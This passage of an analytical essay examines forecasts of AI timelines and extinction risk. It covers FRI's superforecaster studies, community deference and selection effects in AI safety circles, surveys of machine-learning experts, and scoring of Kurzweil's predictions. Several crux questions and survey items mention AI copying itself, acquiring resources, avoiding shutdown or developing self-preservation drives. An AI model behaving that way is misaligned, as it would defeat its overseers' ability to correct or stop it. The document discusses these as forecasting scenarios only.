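Other participants blamed the format. In comments on FRI's announcement, one recalled spending about 90 minutes on one pandemic forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten his reasoning. His dozen teammates were mostly anonymous usernames. Another, who had wanted to set up calls, doubted that people often change their minds in comment threads. According to a reader of the tournament report, 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters dropped out, which left many superforecasters with fewer experts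 to argue with than FRI had intended.

Astral Codex Ten suggested instead that many participants may have barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also answering a dozen other questions. This would explain why superforecasters didn't move towards the experts, but not why experts who already knew the arguments didn't move towards the superforecasters.

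People also find it hard to state very small probabilities consistently. FRI found that members of the public gave extinction risks about a million times lower when asked for odds ("1 in …") than when asked for percentages. An FRI employee thought the effect would be weaker among tournament participants, who had more practice or more settled views. That seems likely, but even a far weaker effect could be as large as the eightfold gap between AI experts and superforecasters.

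### The adversarial collaboration

FRI designed its next study, an adversarial collaboration, partly to answer these complaints. In this kind of study, people who disagree work together to find out why, and agree in advance on what evidence would change each person's mind. Rosenberg and colleagues ran the study in April and May 2023 and published the report in 2024. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, followed in 2025.

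The researchers recruited 11 "sceptics" (nine superforecasters and two experts) who had given less than a 1% chance of extinction from AI and explained their reasoning well. The other 11 were "concerned" participants whom the researchers expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the project, recommended people for this group, and the researchers then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. Many of the concerned group came through the effective altruism community, so the study fairly approximates a debate between an enthusiast community and outsiders. The initial gap between the groups can't be used to estimate how much typical members of either side disagree, because the researchers chose people for disagreeing.

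The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Sceptics read recommended essays on AI risk and attended question sessions with specialists, including one from Google DeepMind. The groups also argued on a forum and in about 35 moderated one-hour video calls, where participants had to summarise each other's views. The sceptics therefore heard far more of the other side's case than most superforecasters in the tournament did.

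The median sceptic's probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The definition covered extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years. The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points and by about 8% in log odds.

Little of this movement came from persuasion. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one gave a reason that sounds like an argument from the debate, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arose. Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. The sceptics' average still fell, from 0.54% to 0.46%.

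Rosenberg and colleagues argue that misunderstanding was not the main obstacle, because each group could summarise the other's best arguments. The summaries did match well, except that a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics had left out one of the concerned group's arguments, that human survival requires many things to go right, several of them unlikely. The omission matters because one of the sceptics' main arguments was that extinction requires many things to go wrong. If each side thinks the other's outcome needs a long chain of events, they disagree partly about which outcome is the default, and the sceptics may not have noticed that difference.

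In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says he sees no evidence that people would have agreed after 1,000 hours, though nobody has tested this. If 80 hours of reading and debate moved the median sceptic by 0.02 percentage points, an article or forum post is unlikely to move an ordinary reader much.

### What each side said would change its mind

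Participants also looked for cruxes, questions with answers due by 2030 that would change people's forecasts of catastrophe. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas. Participants then spent about ten minutes each on 33 of the questions and about an hour each on four. For each one, they gave the probability of the event and their probability of catastrophe if it happened. The researchers calculated the remaining number from

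P(catastrophe) = P(event) × P(catastrophe if event) + P(no event) × P(catastrophe if no event).

In one of the researchers' examples, Alice thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If AI does this, she will raise her probability of catastrophe to 28%, so to be consistent, she must lower it to 15.7% if it does not. By their measure, learning the answer in 2030 would give Alice about 2% of the information she would gain from learning whether the catastrophe will happen. That makes the question roughly as informative as the concerned group's best questions.

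The forecasts can also show whether the groups would weigh the same event differently. Dividing the odds of catastrophe if an event happens by the original odds gives the implied likelihood ratio. The table lists these ratios, calculated from the group medians, with an original probability of catastrophe of 25% for the concerned group and 0.1% for the sceptics. "Alignment" means getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend.

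| If this happens by 2030 | Concerned group's risk | Odds multiplied by | Sceptics' risk | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1 | 1% | 10 |
| AI kills large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events | 17% | 0.6 | 1.3% | 13 |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 40% | 2 | 0.2% | 2 |
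| Most people who have studied it carefully accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 2% | 0.06 | 0.1% | 1 |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 6% | 0.2 | 0.1% | 1 |
| The median superforecaster sees at least a 5% chance of extinction from AI | 28% | 1.2 | 1% | 10 |

The groups would react almost identically to a major war but very differently to most of the other events. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that a group with enthusiast ties and its critics weigh evidence differently. A demonstration of dangerous abilities would shock the sceptics, who gave it a 1% chance, but would be less surprising to the concerned group, who gave it 25%. Theoretical progress on alignment would greatly reassure the concerned group but would not change the median sceptic's forecast.

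These ratios are rough because each group had only 11 people and the medians can come from different people. The answers also changed with the time people spent on them. In a ten-minute version of the METR question, the median sceptic's risk estimate rose only to 0.25%. In a ten-minute version of the question about deadly events, the concerned group's risk estimate rose to 37% instead of falling to 17%. Participants may also have pictured different events. When asked about an AI that "resists shutdown", a worried person may imagine it defying a government, while a sceptic may imagine something that barely meets the definition.

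Both groups would react most to news that people like themselves had changed their minds. The sceptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried, and the concerned group's was whether alignment researchers would become less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants are more likely to be treating trusted peers as a source of information than giving in to social pressure. Either way, evidence may reach the two groups through different people. If alignment researchers halved their estimates, the concerned group would lower its own, but the sceptics would not. Rosenberg and colleagues expect this question to push the two sides further apart than any other due by 2030.

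The METR question would narrow the gap most for the largest number of pairs. For one representative pair, a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%, it should close the gap by only about one percentage point. Most of that would come from the concerned participant lowering their forecast if METR did not find these abilities. If METR did find them, this pair would end up further apart in percentage points.

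Arithmetic partly explains why the expected changes are small. A consistent forecaster's current probability equals the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. Someone at 0.1% can therefore see at most a 10% chance of later moving to 1% or higher, because 10% × 1% is already 0.1%. So a typical sceptic, however open-minded, could not have expected the answer to any single question to bring them close to the concerned group.

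### What they still disagreed about

The two groups largely agreed about how capable AI will become. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. They also gave similar probabilities, 30% for sceptics and 40% for concerned participants, that AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years, such as halving the population or making most people miserable.

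The two groups disagreed mainly about speed. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force determining the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The concerned group gave a 43% chance of economic growth above 15% in at least one year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. Like the sceptics, economists in FRI's later survey accepted that AI might become very capable but expected much less change to follow.

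Rosenberg and colleagues trace this to general views of how the world works. Sceptics tended to assume that change is usually slow and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. Concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of humans wiped out many less intelligent species. A reader of FRI's summary objected that the concerned group may not especially like long arguments, but may need them because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the record. Another reader replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, no matter who needs them, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a bad sign. This is a reasonable argument for caution, but it depends on accuracy over a year or two carrying over to questions about 2100, which nobody has been able to test.

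### Forecasts repeated over time

Superforecasters changed their views more in response to real events than they had in response to debate. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panellists how important AI would be by 2040 on Nate Silver's scale, where level 8 is comparable to electricity. It then compared the answers of people who responded both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters.

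| Group | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17 of a level in nine months, with no organised debate. Over the same period, the gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81. Superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, despite their reputation among AI enthusiasts for underreacting to AI, but they also started lower and so had more room to move.

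About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% rose by more than a level and 11% fell by more than a level. The average forecast rose even though many people lowered theirs. These numbers can't show whether the groups weighed evidence differently, because nobody recorded what each person had seen in those nine months. Superforecasters may have followed AI news more closely than the public, or reacted more strongly to the same news.

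People closer to the enthusiast communities brought their forecasts forward by years in 2022, while the tournament was running. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had estimated a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2050. By 2022 she had moved that date to 2040. One tournament team noted that the Metaculus median for a weak form of AGI had moved six years closer that year, and that its forecast for AGI had moved 15 years closer within months. Hadshar reports that when the tournament closed on 31 October, the Metaculus medians were 2028 for weak AGI and 2040 for a stronger version. Superforecasters were reading about these changes, and some teams cited them as a reason to expect AI sooner, but the superforecasters' median for advanced AI was still 2060. The definitions differ, so only part of the gap reflects different judgments.

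If a community's forecast dates only ever moved earlier, that would be a reason to distrust them, because a forecaster who can predict the direction of their next revision should make it now. Dates moving earlier during one year of striking progress isn't enough to show this fault, since that year's news did support earlier dates. The concerned participants of 2023 also show that people with ties to these communities can revise in the reassuring direction, although they revised the risk of catastrophe rather than a date.

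Forecasts can also move to later dates just because time has passed, without any change of mind. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, and that it is 50% likely within 20 years. After five years with no AGI and no other news, the 50% point is still 20 years away, so its calendar date has moved five years later. A forecaster who kept the original date would have become more optimistic about the pace of progress.

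None of these studies randomly assigned enthusiasts and experts to see the same new evidence. A direct test would record each person's probability, show half of each group a real result they hadn't seen and the other half something irrelevant, then ask again. It would need far more people than the adversarial collaboration had. If individual changes in log odds have a standard deviation of 1, the test would need almost 400 people in each group, half of them controls, to reliably distinguish a group that doubles its odds from one that triples them. With 11 people on each side and no controls, a study could reliably detect a difference only if one group multiplied its odds by more than three times as much as the other.

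## How enthusiast communities handle arguments: field studies and members' accounts

Most people hear the case for fast AI progress from forums, reading groups, friends and employers, so the arguments they know depend partly on who passes them on. Evidence about this comes from an academic field study, a few small surveys and members' own complaints. Nearly all of it concerns the AI safety community, whose members try to prevent advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. They fear the technology more than the Extropians did, but many are rationalists or effective altruists who expect AGI soon.

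### A field study of AI safety

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) examines how the AI safety community develops and sustains itself. The paper calls it an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. In a podcast interview, Overthink's *Episode 101*, Ahmed says that she and four colleagues at Princeton began in 2022 with the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. They also interviewed people in the field.

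The study identifies four practices that hold the community together: online community-building (forums and career advice), AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues use an imaginary computer science student to show how these connect. She joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job building language models. In her spare time she reads safety research on the forums. At every stage she gets her arguments, advice and contacts from overlapping groups of people.

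Ahmed adds in the interview that most members came from computing, engineering, mathematics and statistics, with some from philosophy and physics, and that they read the same few books. They post research on forums without peer review, and others build on it quickly because the subject feels urgent. Philanthropies within the movement pay for much of the work. Many of the people she met wanted somewhere to discuss these ideas without stigma, and some wore effective altruism clothing while saying they weren't effective altruists. Someone who joined for companionship might still adopt the group's AI timelines.

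The study has no comparison group, so it can't show that weak arguments spread more easily in AI safety than in academic fields. Those fields also have favourite books, funders and prizes, and machine-learning researchers routinely build on papers that nobody has reviewed. Starting with a major funder may also have led the researchers to the best-organised part of the community. They also didn't score anyone's forecasts, and true claims could spread through the same channels as false ones.

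Ahmed is also a critic of the people she studies. She calls the public release of ChatGPT a marketing stunt and says that institutions "fell for this hype", which takes a side on whether the community is right. Her study appeared in a journal issue of critical work on AI. According to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the issue started from the view that a small group of industrialists seems to limit what people can say in mainstream computer science publications. Critics also choose their subject, so selection can affect their conclusions as much as it can affect enthusiasts'. In 2024, Ahmed wondered what people who expected AGI within three to five years would say once that time had passed, which will be between 2027 and 2029.

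Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes the milder criticism that researchers who built their own intellectual world outside universities lost some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks. One reader objected that safety researchers publish at conferences, and that people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, have worked with critics who consider AI a normal technology. Another agreed with the article, adding that people who mostly talk to each other don't learn to explain themselves to anyone else. McCluskey had the same difficulty with sceptics in the 2022 tournament.

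### Which arguments members hear

In January 2023, Nuño Sempere, a forecaster on the Samotsvety team, explained in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* why he distrusted very high estimates of the risk, such as an 80% chance of catastrophe by 2070, though he still considered it important. One reason was that a small, intelligent community had spent years finding and spreading arguments for the danger, while no group had put similar effort into finding arguments against it. The community also loses the objections of people who leave because they find the case unconvincing. Sempere was also uneasy about the community's social dynamics and about long chains of reasoning that use imprecise concepts.

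The effect could be large. Suppose there are ten sound, independent arguments on each side, and each argument in favour multiplies the odds by 1.5 while each argument against divides them by 1.5. Someone who starts at 10% and hears all twenty will stay at 10%. If the community has found eight arguments in favour and only two against, the same person's odds rise by a factor of 1.5⁶, or about 11, and they end at 56%. Checking each argument wouldn't help, because all ten are sound. They would have to ask who had looked for arguments, and on which side.

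The numbers in the example are invented, and nobody knows how lopsided the real search has been. Some members look for the other side's arguments. Grace, for example, had published a long list of counterarguments three months before Sempere wrote. Sceptics' arguments are also filtered, since companies that sell AI have reasons to publicise the view that it is safe.

A dispute over an 80,000 Hours career guide shows how a claim can gain credibility without published evidence. A draft said that many experts "now" thought current machine-learning methods could plausibly produce transformative AI. A reviewer objected that the wording implied that a growing share of experts held this view, and asked for evidence. One of the main people behind Anthropic wanted to keep the claim, and the writer kept it without citing a source, trusting that person and others to know the field. The writer later explained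 on the Effective Altruism Forum that many other conversations had supported the claim and that it seemed too modest to need more research. The writer also admitted worrying that the community had a selection bias towards short timelines. The reviewer thought the claim was probably true but still wanted the reasons published.

Conclusions can also spread without the reasoning behind them. In *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a reviewer warns that reading-group members may skim the texts and come away believing the conclusions without understanding the arguments. The reviewer guessed that somewhere between 20% and 80% of effective altruists misread the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. The thesis implies that dangerous goals are possible, but in the reviewer's experience people took it to show that such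 goals are very likely.

### Whose timelines members repeat

A popular reply to Sempere linked to Sam Clarke's 2022 post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*. Clarke suspected that few people who quote a timeline have worked it out themselves, and that everything the community knows about timelines may come from the same ten or so people. Members who hear a date from many friends could then count one opinion many times. Suppose a person starts at even odds of AGI by some date, then hears from three friends. If each friend has found separate evidence that doubles the odds, the person should move to 8 to 1, or 89%, but only to 2 to 1, or 67%, if all three are repeating one report.

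Members who replied to Clarke disagreed about what counts as deference. Clarke defines it as giving weight to other people's beliefs without engaging with their arguments, so someone persuaded by an argument is not deferring. One member doubted that people can tell the difference. A listener who hears technical reasons for a short timeline may think those reasons persuaded them when the speaker's reputation did. Another member pointed out that people can also "anti-defer", for example by treating the pessimism of a critic such as Gary Marcus as a reason to expect AGI sooner.

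Deference can still lead to the right answer. One member recalled asking more than a dozen people in 2018 why they thought AI would soon pass a certain threshold. They said that smart people they trusted believed it, and that belief traced back to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, so their answers amounted to roughly one good piece of evidence. Hassabis was right, and AI passed the threshold about a year later.

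*Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports a survey in which 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum named the three people or sources they deferred to most. The two most common answers were themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as common as any other answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next. Giving three points to a first choice, two to a second and one to a third barely changed the results. Clarke was surprised by how many people relied on their own view and how few relied on Metaculus or the AI Impacts surveys.

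These results partly support both sides. Many respondents claimed a view of their own, but those who deferred mostly chose from a handful of people. Clarke grouped several of these people together because their views rest on similar assumptions. Anyone could take the survey, and having an independent view is prestigious in these communities. A reader suggested that the survey measured who people *claim* to defer to. Clarke also suspects that some of the less popular sources themselves defer to the popular ones, which would mean that fewer people shape these views than the results suggest.

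Interviews with specialists found more variety. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked them to answer from their own understanding rather than defer to others. They disagreed with the community's standard views more than he had expected. This is an encouraging sign of specialists' independence, but because of that instruction, it doesn't show how much they defer in everyday conversation.

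Community members may also focus on early dates for practical reasons. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* gives about a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within 2.5 years and 50% within five, and says that deferring to other experts would not lengthen these estimates much. The commenter also argues for focusing on short timelines, partly because work done now would matter more if timelines are short. People who accept that argument will discuss early dates more than their own forecasts would suggest, so a newcomer could overestimate how likely the group thinks those dates are.

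### Whether other experts know the arguments

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* surveyed AI experts, most of whom were outside the safety community. He e-mailed 1,090 people, mainly authors at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. Only 27% agreed that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI, which he defined as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

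Field found two clusters of opinion. Some experts saw future AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that it will have no goals of its own, that people can always turn it off, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. Other experts saw it as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. These are tendencies more than separate camps, because Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

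He also asked about technical terms. The table shows the share of respondents who had never heard of each concept or had only heard of it.

| Concept | All experts | Academics |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI that is more capable than people) | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence (different goals lead to the same subgoals, such as self-preservation) | 63% | 70% |
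| Empirical risk minimisation (a basic idea in machine-learning theory) | 43% | 26% |
| Markov random fields (a type of statistical model) | 41% | 44% |

The claim in the paper's abstract that only 21% of experts had heard of instrumental convergence overstates the gap. 21% knew the term well or fairly well, and another 16% knew a little about it. Many experts also didn't know specialised machine learning terms. Experts can also know the idea without knowing the term, since 51% agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI.

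Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. Of the people who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. But safety researchers know such terms because they chose to work on safety, often after finding the arguments for it convincing, and most of those in the sample came from a single fellowship programme. The published percentages are consistent with there being only eight safety researchers in the sample. If all eight knew the term and none agreed with the statement, as their average answer suggests, excluding them would raise the 15% to almost 25% and shrink the gap by about a third.

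An experiment within the survey tested the explanation more directly. Field randomly assigned participants to read a passage by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a dramatic near-term scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a news article that didn't mention AGI. Concern about catastrophe rose slightly afterward, but too little to rule out chance, and very different texts had similar effects. Only 87 people got that far, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Each passage also took less than five minutes to read.

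Some respondents had clearly met the arguments before and rejected them. One objected that the reading extrapolated from computing power just as Kurzweil had when he compared transistors with neurons. Such respondents probably ignore the arguments because they don't think they deserve attention. Others may never have read them, because researchers have little reason to read outside their own speciality. Field's data are consistent with both explanations. Still, 80 hours of reading and debate barely changed the sceptics' views in the adversarial collaboration, so lack of exposure is unlikely to be the main reason for the disagreement.

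### The certainty trough

MacKenzie (1998), in *The Certainty Trough*, argues that the people most certain about a technology are those who are committed to it but only use the knowledge others produce about it. They see the results without the difficulties. The people who produce that knowledge are fairly uncertain because they know how the tests can mislead, and opponents and outsiders are uncertain too. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the middle group sits in a trough. The idea grew out of MacKenzie's research on nuclear missile guidance.

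Forum regulars who don't build AI seem to belong in the middle group. Testing the trough's prediction requires a measure of certainty, because a person can expect AGI early and still be very unsure when it will come. One option is to divide the number of years between a group's 10% and 90% dates by the number of years until its 50% date, so that a lower ratio means more certainty. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, counting from 2013, the ratio is 1.6 for the AGI conference attendees and 1.2 for the most-cited AI authors. The academics who had produced much of the field's knowledge were therefore more certain, the opposite of what the trough predicts. However, these are ratios of group medians, and many AGI attendees were researchers too.

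Field's survey fits the idea better. Across his nine statements, the safety researchers' average answers were 1.1 points from neutral on a five-point scale, compared with 0.4 for academics and 0.5 for people in industry. But a group split evenly between two firm, opposing opinions also averages near neutral, so academics may have disagreed with one another more without being less certain individually. Safety researchers also produce knowledge themselves, so they don't clearly belong in MacKenzie's middle group.

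The confidence of company leaders such as Altman and Amodei may fit MacKenzie's account, even though few people seem closer to the technology. They run organisations and mostly learn about experiments from the staff who do them, and on his account a committed manager could be more certain than those staff. LEAP's industry respondents gave unremarkable forecasts, which is compatible with this, but few of them worked at the leading companies. If the researchers who train the models turned out to be as certain as their leaders, MacKenzie's certainty trough would describe AI poorly.

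Missile engineers could also compare predicted accuracy with test flights. AI researchers can't test their long-range forecasts this way, and someone who knows every weakness of today's models may know little about AI in 2040. Working closely on AI might therefore make people cautious about current results but not about AGI.

### Practices meant to correct bias

Members of enthusiast communities publish their probabilities, bet on them, score forecasts, share data and pay for criticism, which should help to counter these problems. Few professions do as much, but nobody has tested whether these habits make members' long-range views more accurate.

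Bets make overconfidence costly, but many reveal less about beliefs than they seem to. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. Caplan's paying first avoids the problem that nobody can collect after the world ends. It also makes the bet resemble a 13-year loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, which a borrower might accept without expecting a catastrophe. Kurzweil's bet with Kapor is more informative about timelines because it specifies a test and a deadline. People also choose which bets to accept, so their bets are not a representative sample of their beliefs.

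Prizes can bring in arguments that a community would not produce by itself. The paper that gives transformative AGI less than a 1% chance by 2043 was an entry in a 2023 contest run by Open Philanthropy, which funds much of the work on AI risk. The contest partly answers Sempere's complaint that nobody was looking for counterarguments. To find out whether such a contest changes minds, the organisers would have to record the judges' forecasts before and after they read the entries.

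The clearest successes are corrections of factual errors. Grace could find Armstrong and Sotala's error because the data were public, and criticism from Bouchard and others led the Forecasting Research Institute to correct its 23% figure for rapid progress. Enthusiasts might have liked to keep that figure, so criticism can remove a claim that suits them. But Armstrong and Sotala's error went uncorrected for four years, and errors that nobody has noticed can't be counted.

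Members can also use published data to challenge claims about what experts believe. *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that the median expert gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The title is fair for readers who had heard only the 2047 date for HLMI, but not for those who had heard AI Impacts' 50% date of 2116 for all occupations, which is later than both of the post's dates.

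Numbers can also make a weak argument look stronger than it is. One forum critic praises the forecasting culture but complains that members put invented numbers into a simple model and present the alarming result as a forecast, citing the *AI 2027* timelines model as the main example. An explicit model lets critics see which assumption drives the result, but this helps only readers who inspect the model. Scored forecasts are a stronger check, because a bad score is harder to explain away than a bad argument.

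## How accurate long-range futurist predictions have been

Most forecasts of AGI aren't due yet, but many older predictions about technology can now be checked. Futurists described what life would be like in 2009, 2014 or 2019, usually without giving probabilities or exact criteria for success. Scoring such loose predictions takes several judgment calls, and careful reviewers have given the same futurist scores ranging from 7% to 94%.

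### Scoring a loose prediction

Scorers have to begin by dividing a text into separate claims, and how they divide it can change the result. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, while local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer scored this as two claims and marked the first false and the second true. That makes Kurzweil half right, although the true claim only predicted that local roads would stay mostly the same. If the statement were scored as one claim, it would be false.

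People disagree about how many predictions a text contains. In January 2010, Kurzweil counted 108 predictions about 2009 in his book. By that October he counted 147, and outside assessors later counted 172. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer also got inconsistent counts from the language model GPT-4o. Asked to list the predictions in one newspaper article by the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, it found between 6 and 17 on different runs, even with settings meant to make its answers repeatable.

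Scoring a prediction also requires a deadline. Kurzweil predicted that a top supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion operations a second by 2009. He defended the prediction as only a few years off because IBM was due to switch on such a machine in 2012. But by his own account, that machine would be nearly eight times as fast as the fastest one running in 2010, so his three-year error meant he had overestimated speed by a factor of almost eight. The State of AI Report, which grades its own yearly predictions, counts those that come true late as misses because "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". This is the right rule for AI timelines because people disagree mostly about the dates.

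Accuracy scores also depend on who judges the predictions. Judges may mark a prediction wrong because they haven't heard of a product that exists, or right because they think a rare product is common. Forecasters who judge their own predictions have an interest in scoring well.

Finally, a hit rate means little without a baseline, which is the score that an informed person would have got at the time. One simple way to use it is

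skill = (hit rate − baseline)/(1 − baseline).

A forecaster with a 50% hit rate has a skill of 44% if the baseline is 10%, but only 17% if it is 40%. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010) gives reason to suspect some baselines are high. Admirers credit Kurzweil with predicting in 1990 that people would use networked computers for everyday tasks, but France's Minitel service already had almost three million terminals for this in 1987.

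Events seem obvious once they have happened, so a baseline of how likely they seemed beforehand is hard to reconstruct. One reader of Kurzweil's 1999 book remembered marking in the margins, as a high-school student, whether each prediction seemed right. A few hundred copies marked this way would provide the baseline that every assessment of Kurzweil lacks.

### One prediction under four rules

Kurzweil also predicted that by 2009 computers with high-resolution displays would range from the size of rings, pins and credit cards to that of thin books. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) rates this as "essentially correct". He cites book-sized computers and the iPod nano, a music player that had a screen, was not much larger than a credit card and that people wore on their clothes, but he gives no example of a ring-sized computer.

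The software engineer Dan Luu marked a similar statement false in 2022 because it required computers in all four sizes, and only the book-sized ones existed. Luu worked from a Wikipedia summary that leaves out the display, so the two men scored slightly different claims. The table shows how much the scoring rule matters even if everyone agrees about which devices existed.

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
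| One claim, and all four sizes must exist | 0 of 1 |
| Four claims, and only the thin book counts | 1 of 4 |
| Four claims, and an iPod nano counts as both a pin and a credit card | 3 of 4 |
| One claim, which passes if it is nearly true or soon will be | 1 of 1 |

The top row applies Luu's rule and the bottom row applies Kurzweil's. Splitting the claim gives Kurzweil credit for the part that was easiest to foresee, because portable computers were already close to the size of a book in 1999.

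### Kurzweil's record

Kurzweil rated 115 (78%) of his 147 predictions for 2009 as entirely correct, 12 (8%) as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. His claim to be 86% accurate combines the first two categories. He repeated it to Fortune (2017), while naming self-driving cars by 2009 as a miss.

Kurzweil calls a prediction "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within a couple of years. He defends the category with his Turing-test bet against Kapor. If a computer first passes in 2033, four years late, he will lose the bet, but he thinks his vision of the future will have been right, because his critics say that passing the test will take centuries or never happen. That is a fair point about whose general picture was better, but it doesn't help anyone who needs the date. Kurzweil himself says he began studying technology trends because inventions usually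 fail through bad timing.

Outsiders have rated Kurzweil's predictions much less favorably. Stuart Armstrong, who also worked on the MIRI collection of AI predictions, recruited volunteers to rate the predictions for 2009 on a five-point scale from true to false. *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) reports their ratings and those of a separate group from Youtopia, a site that awarded points for volunteering. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019 from the same book. In the table, "right" includes weakly true and essentially correct, and "wrong" includes weakly false. The remaining statements were partially correct or undecidable.

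| Assessor | Year predicted | Statements | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2013 | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers, 2013 | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2020 | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 65% |
| Luu, 2022 | Mostly 2009 and 2019 | 59 | 7% | 93% |

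The share of predictions rated true or weakly true fell from 42% for those looking ten years ahead to 24% for those looking twenty years ahead. This is probably the most useful comparison here, because both sets come from one book and Armstrong used the same scale for both, so much of the difference is likely due to the longer time span. For 2019, 34 volunteers gave 3,078 ratings: 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and about 50% false.

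Kurzweil's least accurate predictions were about virtual reality. The volunteers who rated his predictions all judged it false that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images and that a fully convincing artificial sense of touch would be widely available. They rated his prediction that an underclass would still exist as the most accurate. His prediction that people would protect their privacy with near-unbreakable encryption while databases recorded almost everything they did was more impressive, and they rated it almost as highly.

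Luu objects that these percentages count ratings rather than predictions. Volunteers could skip statements, and 12% of ratings being "true" does not mean that 12% of the statements were true. If each statement gets its average rating, rounded to the nearest point on the scale, 3 of the 105 are rated true and 32 false. Another reader's reanalysis found 6 true statements using the median rating and 14 using the most common rating.

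Averaging the ratings makes it equally hard for a statement to count as true or as false. If 34 people rate a statement, five who call it false can keep it from counting as true, even if the other 29 all call it true. False statements still outnumber true ones by more than ten to one.

Most of Armstrong's assessors came through LessWrong, a forum with a strong interest in technology. The volunteers for 2020 included Zvi Mowshowitz, Nuño Sempere and Daniel Kokotajlo, all of whom make or comment on AI forecasts. Luu doubts that votes from this community mean much. Its interest in technology could have made the assessors lenient, or keen to distance themselves from a famous optimist. Either way, they were far stricter than Kurzweil, and the Youtopia volunteers were stricter still. The score for 2009 differed by 12 points between the two groups of judges, which gives a reasonable idea of how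 precise any of these figures are.

The statements also overlap. Several of the misses for 2019 follow from one mistaken expectation about virtual reality, and many others depend on how fast chips improve. If the correlation between any two results were only 0.1, 105 statements would be equivalent to about nine independent ones under the formula for effective sample size given earlier. Small differences between such scores therefore mean little.

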